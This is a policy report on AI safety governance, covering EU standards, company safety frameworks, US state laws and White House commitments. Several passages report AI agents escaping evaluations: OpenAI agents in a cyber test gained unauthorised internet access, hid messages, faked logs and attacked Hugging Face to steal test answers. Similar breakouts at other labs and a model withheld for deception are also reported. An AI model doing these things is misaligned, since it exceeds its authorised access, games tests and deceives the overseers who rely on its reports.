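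For example, two companies might sell software that screens job applications. One lets rejection rates for equally qualified men and women differ by at most 2 percentage points, and the other allows 8. Both could plausibly follow the standard if they can justify their limits with evidence and they test against them. Their products would treat applicants quite differently even though their documents would look very similar.

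The JRC defends this approach by arguing that a general standard may not be able to set measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for sorting job applications could be deadly in a medical device. In its brief, the JRC does want standards to be specific about how companies choose their thresholds and what evidence they must keep. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards also calls for reproducible tests.

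This is a good argument against one limit for all AI, but not against limits for particular uses. In 2024 the JRC noted that standards on accuracy in language and image systems were being developed, and these may include more measurable tests. Procedures are also useful by themselves, because a company that writes down its limit before testing will find it harder to explain away a bad result, and an inspector can ask why it chose 8 points when its competitor managed 2.

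### A code of practice for general-purpose models

None of these standards covers the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A high-risk product built on such a model must meet the high-risk requirements, but the model's developer has different duties. The Commission had not requested any standards for those duties by October 2026, according to the European Parliament, so the most capable models are outside the EU's harmonised standards for now.

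The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Independent experts wrote it in under ten months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, whose developers must address what the Act calls systemic risks. These include cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

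About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with the same maximum fines as under Article 50. Meta, which did not sign, has to meet the same legal requirements as Google, which did, but must show its compliance in some other way.

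A signatory can use the code as evidence that it complies, but signing does not give it the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the 2026 regulation that codes of practice have "limited legal effect". They also removed the Commission's power to approve this code through a binding act, and the Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

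The number of large companies that signed is weak evidence of what they would have done without a law, because each already had to comply with the Act and the code offered a convenient way to do so. Even Meta's refusal was partly a disagreement about how far the legal duties go.

Much of the code also concerns how companies are organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, under which a company must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The Commission published this analysis, with a checklist, fifteen months after the code because companies needed more guidance on what the commitment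 means.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominate JTC 21. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, sent the Commission a list of questions in September 2025. The group wants the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients.

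In its reply, the European Commission cited a 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also argued that companies should play a central part because they have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. Organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions follow the committee's work with EU funding. The small-business group chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the risk-management draft. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

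The survey is weak evidence, however. The Commission holds no official statistics on who the experts work for, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. "Independent" experts may include consultants with corporate clients. A headcount also doesn't show who does most of the drafting, and a large company can pay for drafting time more easily than a charity can.

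Secrecy about committee members' affiliations is harder to defend than industry's presence on the committees. The Hydrolevel boiler case showed that a member's employer can matter a great deal. Yet the code of conduct at CEN and CENELEC restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. When asked, the European Commission said that it did not hold this information and that releasing working documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

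On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency around the AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The Commission does not have to follow her recommendations, but it usually has to explain a refusal.

### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling the texts. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue page from the German standards body DIN, offers the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. At that price, ten standards would cost about €1,500, which is a small expense for a company selling medical AI but could easily deter a charity or a job applicant who wants to know what the rules require.

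The EU's Court of Justice has weakened the case for charging for access to harmonised standards. It ruled in 2016 that these standards form part of EU law, and in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European Commission (2024) now acknowledges that people can request them under the EU's rules on access to documents.

The European Commission holds that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission lists it. On this reading, the public should be able to obtain EN 18286 now, but not the drafts that people could still influence. Anyone may comment during the enquiry, but this is of limited use to people who can't afford the text.

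### Was the delay avoidable?

Defenders of the committees attribute the delay to the need for consensus. CEN-CENELEC describes JTC 21 as having the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, and more participants usually means more disagreement. The subject was also new, particularly the idea of treating a violation of fundamental rights as a product risk.

That explains much of the delay. The first deadline was also unrealistic. It came only eight months after the Act entered into force, and the Commission had written its request before the legal text was final. But the October 2025 measures gave up some of the consensus by handing six drafts to a small group.

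The Commission could have prepared a substitute much earlier. When suitable standards are missing, the Act lets it write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any and might issue guidance instead. Its specifications might have been worse than the committee's standards, because the Commission has fewer people with experience of building these systems. Even so, a temporary set covering the main requirements could have reduced the need to postpone the law.

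### The dates

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Need documented** | April 2021 at the latest | 2023 at the latest |
| **First written standard** | July 2026 (EN 18286) | July 2025 (Code of Practice); no harmonised standard |
| **Most of the market complying** | No good figures | No good figures |
| **Mandate in force** | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 for new models; enforcement from August 2026 |

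More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the first standard written for it. Providers of systems that are high-risk because of their use will have had EN 18286 for almost seventeen months when the law begins to apply to them, but they will probably have had the other standards for much less time.

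## AI companies' safety frameworks and the state laws that bind them

The companies with the most capable models were writing rules for themselves while European committees were still drafting standards for high-risk AI. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by March 2025. The documents look alike, but the companies behave quite differently, and several have since weakened their promises to pause. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers follow the frameworks they publish, but don't limit how dangerous a model may be.

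### How a framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For cyberattacks, it works roughly like this:

1. The framework defines two danger thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
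2. OpenAI tests each new frontier model to see whether it has reached a threshold. It starts with automated tests and adds slower expert studies where it needs them.
3. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well.
4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls.

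This is how a framework should work, but OpenAI relies on its own judgement at every step. Two competent testers could disagree about whether a target is "reasonably" well defended, and the company's leaders can overrule the advisory group. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, recommends ending the leaders' power to overrule the group and making the thresholds measurable.

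### From one framework to twelve

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve published policies that March.

Nine months later the number had not grown. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published a framework by December 2025, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Chinese company Zhipu. It described two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, separately. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The deadline seems to have worked for companies that were already willing to publish, and nobody penalised the rest for missing it.

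The Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine companies, so it is not a full count for 2026. It found fuller frameworks at five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Two of the other four, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had each promised one in Seoul.

According to METR's comparison, the published policies share the same basic parts: tests for severe risks, information security, safeguards on how people can use the model, and ways of holding the company to its rules. Some of the similarity probably comes from shared drafting help, since METR's *Published company policies* also offers example frameworks.

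This convergence is in the companies' written frameworks, and it is incomplete even there. The Future of Life Institute notes that the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### What the companies did

An earlier set of promises is a better test of how AI companies behave. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

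*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed about 76 percent of the time, and settled their disagreements with the rest of the team.

| | Score |
|---|---|
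| **OpenAI** | 83% |
| **Anthropic** | 80% |
| **Google** | 77% |
| **Microsoft** | 73% |
| **Amazon and Meta** | 67% each |
| **The ten other companies, on average** | 41% |
| **All 16, on average** | 53% |

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that signed first also scored higher, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, even the high scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed anything.

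Companies did best where it also suited them commercially. All 16 described what their models could do, which is close to advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public safety information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score on that commitment was 17 percent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports work out at 17.)

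Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two-thirds of the points on model weights, so the need for secrecy explains only part of the low scores.

The AI Safety Index of July 2026 is more recent and relies more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026:

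| | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | B− | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | C | C+ | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C+ |
| **Meta** | D+ | C− | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | D− | D− | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | D− | F |
| **xAI** | F | D | D− |
| **DeepSeek** | F | F | F |
| **Mistral** | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grades come closest to measuring convergence in practice, because they cover tests that companies have run rather than promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, and the other companies scored well below them. That suggests some convergence among the three leaders, although companies can earn the same grade with different tests. xAI has a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure at the company linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

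Four of the eight companies that the institute had also graded the previous winter received a lower overall grade, and one received a higher grade. The comparison is rough because the new edition added two indicators on harm and military use, and each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence.

### Weaker promises, and a model held back

A promise to pause may be the most expensive part of a framework to keep. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets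 the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a durable replacement.

Anthropic's framework went through four versions by the end of 2025 and five more in 2026, according to METR's list. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to reverse the change that version 3.0 made to its pause commitments in February 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it makes a framework a poor standard for others to follow.

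Companies have a reasonable argument for making their promises to pause depend on what rivals do, because a careful company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But such promises work only if the companies agree on when to stop, and so far they have not. The Future of Life Institute points out that companies have publicly called for a joint pause without saying what would trigger it, what would end it or who would judge, and that none has offered to go first.

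Some companies have also become stricter. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Anthropic has let outsiders check some of its work. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The clearest example of a company making a real sacrifice came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

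Holding back a finished model is better evidence of safe practice than any published promise. But this was a single decision, made soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so commercial caution might have led to the same decision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### California makes companies follow their own rules

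California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security against theft and risks from using models internally.

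The duty to comply makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

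The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent of outsiders' involvement, with each major new model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits of whether companies followed their own protocols, but legislators dropped the requirement. Late amendments also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. By comparison, a utility that breaks the grid reliability rules can be fined $1 million a day. Suppose adding the promised safeguards would delay an AI company's release by a month and cost it $200 million in sales. If the company skips them and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the expected fine for one violation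 is at most $500,000. Most of the pressure to comply would have to come from lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from California's SB 53, but legislators amended it in March 2026 to match SB 53 more closely. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this an example of the "Sacramento Effect". The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that New York has opened a register of large developers.

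Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law built on the same template. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Because the states copied one another, AI companies have so far mostly avoided the conflicting state rules that boiler makers faced before they got a national code.

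The main addition in Illinois is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting on 1 January 2028. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, recommend improvements to its compliance procedures and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

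### What an auditor can check

Suppose three companies use the same test, in which a model attempts 100 hacking tasks. Company A's framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves 20 tasks, and Company B's requires them at 60. Company C's requires them when a model gives attackers "significant" help. Each company's new model solves 50.

Company A must add the safeguards, while Company B can release its model without them. An auditor could find both in full compliance. If A skips the safeguards, the auditor has to report a breach, even though A's model is no more dangerous than B's. At Company C, the auditor can check that someone considered the question and recorded an answer, but would struggle to call the answer wrong.

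An audit that checks a company only against its own framework penalises it for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic loosened its pause commitments the month after SB 53 took effect, though competition is at least as likely an explanation as the law. Publishing the frameworks gives companies a reason to promise more, because journalists and customers can compare one company's threshold with another's.

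Audits are still worth having because an auditor can establish whether a company ran its tests before release, whether the published results match the records, and whether the safeguards were switched on. Outsiders have struggled to answer even these questions. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputes this. An auditor with access to the company's records could probably settle much of the argument.

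Access for auditors is a large part of what the Illinois law, SB 315, offers. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated OpenAI's runaway agents in the summer of 2026, they could look only at an 18-day period. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. SB 315 sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

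Audits also require qualified auditors. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. If these laws work well, Illinois may have a larger pool of trustworthy auditors by 2028.

### Laws that point to voluntary standards

Other state laws refer to standards that already exist. The most common are the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Both describe how an organisation should identify and manage AI risks, and neither sets danger thresholds for frontier models. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, compares how states use them:

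| | What the law does with outside standards |
|---|---|
| **Texas** | Gives companies that follow NIST's framework, or a similar one, a defence in court |
| **Colorado, original 2024 law** | Required organisations using AI to align their risk management with a recognised framework, and also offered a defence |
| **California and New York** | Make frontier developers explain how they use outside standards |
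| **Montana** | Requires a risk plan that considers outside standards when AI runs critical infrastructure |

Texas's approach resembles the EU's presumption of conformity because companies don't have to follow the standard, but those that do are safer in court. Colorado's approach was the closest to a mandate, but a state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards.

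Fryc argues that these standards are becoming de facto legal requirements because courts consider industry practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. This is plausible, and UL marks gained much of their force this way. But the two rulings Fryc quotes on reasonable care date from 2000 and 2012, long before NIST wrote its framework, so they only suggest how courts might treat it. Following a standard also does not guarantee protection, since courts have awarded punitive damages against manufacturers that met industry standards but knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

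For frontier AI, the references to technical standards in state laws add little. A company can meet California's requirement by explaining how it uses NIST's guidance, which leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The first year of SB 53

The law's biggest test came in the summer of 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised internet access, left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the evaluation.

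OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. A state official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require injury, death or other harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that faked their logs during a test of hacking skill arguably came close to meeting that definition. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts, and none of them triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

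There is just as little evidence about the frameworks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The summaries of internal risk that companies send to the state are confidential, and the state's first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027.

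*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 more favourably, mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives the government ways to check what they say. This is a sensible first step when nobody knows the right thresholds. However, the most useful evidence of the first year came from companies that voluntarily disclosed their own failures, which SB 53 did not require.

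The incidents have changed opinions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53. A company that already pays for safety work can gain from a law that makes its rivals pay for it too, as boiler and refrigerator makers found.

In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state take over from the companies in setting baseline standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and use, and officials could order a shutdown in an emergency. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, co-author of *Regulatory Markets*.

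Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports one of them, AB 1, because it would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been. He expects AB 1 to pass in similar form. Congress could still block such laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, which nobody has formally introduced, that would override state rules on AI model development for three years.

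### The dates

| | Safety frameworks for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| **Need documented** | July 2023 at the latest, with the White House commitments |
| **First written standard** | September 2023, Anthropic's framework |
| **Most of the market complying** | On paper, by March 2025 (12 of the 20 Seoul signatories); no good figures in practice |
| **Mandate in force** | January 2026 in California; January 2027 in New York and Illinois, with audits in Illinois from January 2028 |

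Most of the Seoul signatories had published a safety framework within 18 months of Anthropic's first one, and California's law took effect ten months later. If Illinois keeps to its schedule, the first mandatory audits will begin more than four years after the first framework.

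## The industry standards body and the White House commitment of 2026

State laws make each AI company follow the safety framework it wrote. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body that could write common rules. They first wanted the federal government to oversee it, but by September they intended to start without that. The same month, six companies signed a safety agreement with the White House that includes outside audits. The agreement has no penalties, and nobody has said how the new body would enforce its rules.

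### A voluntary order and two blocked models

In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have set up a 90-day testing regime for frontier models. CyberScoop reported that he did so hours before the planned announcement because he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

The order Trump signed on 2 June asks less of developers, who may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency runs secret benchmarks, and the results help determine which models the order covers (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The order also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). In July officials were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and rules on who gets early access (Stan,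 *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, 2026).

Officials finished the framework in August but showed it only to the companies. The Yicai journalist 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that it covers closed models but not those whose weights anyone can download. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published it in September. A secret framework makes a poor standard because outsiders can't follow it or check whether others do.

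The government had meanwhile shown that it could stop a model without any licensing law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to Claims Journal (2026). They now had a commercial reason to want predictable rules, as boiler makers did when they faced different rules in each state.

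### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. As Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes it, the body would work like this:

1. It sets benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models, and updates them as AI improves. Other models, such as those from most startups and universities, are exempt.
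2. Developers share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Federal agencies help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

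Industry would pay most of the cost. Developers would help design the first tests, but the standards body would later write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

Google had already published a similar plan in June, and the lawyer Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, dates his own version to April. But Hassabis's essay won unusually wide support. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes AI regulation, preferred its proposal to direct government control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already helped draft a plan for a body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

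Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But a draft executive order that would have given it federal oversight failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

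The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. In late September, its enforcement powers were still unknown and it had no chief executive. It also can't carry out the last step of Hassabis's plan without the government, because a private body can't bar anyone from the American market.

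### How FINRA makes brokers comply

All these plans are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA also licenses the people who work for these firms and is funded by its members' fees.

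FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires firms that trade securities for the public to join. The SEC must approve FINRA's new rules and can change existing ones. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Expulsion is a serious threat to a broker because membership is compulsory. Suppose following a rule costs a broker $3 million and breaking it always brings a $1 million fine. The fine alone would not deter the broker. But if the business is worth $200 million, a 2 percent chance of expulsion adds $4 million to the expected penalty, raising it to $5 million. An AI company expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models.

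| | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory by law | Voluntary |
| **Government supervisor** | The SEC | None |
| **Legal force of its rules** | Binding on members | None, unless members accept them by contract |
| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not decided |
| **Appeals** | To the SEC, then a federal court | No route set by law |
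| **Board** | 12 public members and 10 from industry | Not decided; Hassabis proposed an independent majority |

The authority would therefore start out more like NERC before 2007, when the grid body had written rules but no penalties, than like FINRA.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump. (Some reports list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead.) Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the agreement, whose four points are roughly these:

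- Each company adopts internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- It gives the staff who oversee safety enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems or using them without permission.
- It has outsiders assess its work.
- An independent committee of its board reviews the company's progress.

The White House announced no way to enforce any of this. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, considers it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

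A White House task force on AI, which adopted its charter in October (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), agreed deadlines with the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form a team to monitor model safety |
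| **31 December 2026** | Hire an outside auditor |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| **31 January 2027** | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The dates are useful because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. But there is no deadline for finishing the audit, and the agreement had produced no published audit by early December. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one.

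The commitment also lacks detail. The task force and the companies have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting. Each company writes its own minimum standards, as it does under the state laws. The planned authority could fix this by writing common standards and certifying auditors, but the companies are due to choose their auditors before it is likely to be ready.

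Courts may put more pressure on the companies than the agreement does. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors that its AI could lead to "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

### Would a stronger body work?

FINRA's record suggests that legal powers don't guarantee tough enforcement. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. FINRA can also label risky firms "restricted" to warn investors. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labelled none in the first year, though SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. That record is hard to defend, even though SLCG has some interest in finding fault because it advises firms that bring securities lawsuits.

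Another worry is that companies would pay their own examiner. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to the credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis were paid by the firms whose debt they rated. They would let industry money fund shared testing tools but not decisions about what "safe" means, and would leave the testing to independent organisations. They also want companies to commit funding and model access together for several years, since today a company can refuse access to its next release. These are good suggestions, but adopting them would require the three companies planning the authority to give up much of their control.

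Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" unless companies also have to fix what the testers find (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons but wants a clear plan for making the system mandatory.

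Defenders mostly cite speed and expertise. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets federal agencies pay. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow for frontier AI, although the newspaper had earlier published an argument for abolishing FINRA because it is unaccountable. Private drafting can also be slow. The EU's first standard for high-risk AI took more than three years after the Commission requested it, and the committee included many industry experts.

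Thomas also expects members to want the rules enforced against one another, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. That is plausible when a supervisor can step in, but companies in a small voluntary group might just as easily agree to overlook each other's failures.

Smaller companies have reason to worry about who writes the rules. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion but 20 percent for one earning $100 million. Thomas replies that anyone training a frontier model already spends far more than that on computing. He still wants the government to decide which companies have to join, since established firms could set the boundary to suit themselves, but the planned authority has no supervisor to do this.

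Antitrust law also limits what competitors can agree to do. Shared test methods are probably legal, but a coordinated slowdown could look like a deal to hold back products. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust claims. The government could also buy AI only from companies that meet approved standards, much as the one-watt order used federal purchasing to reduce standby power.

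### Competing bills in Congress

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the power from its first day to block dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can block unsafe aircraft (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Several bills would give the government or outside auditors a less powerful role.

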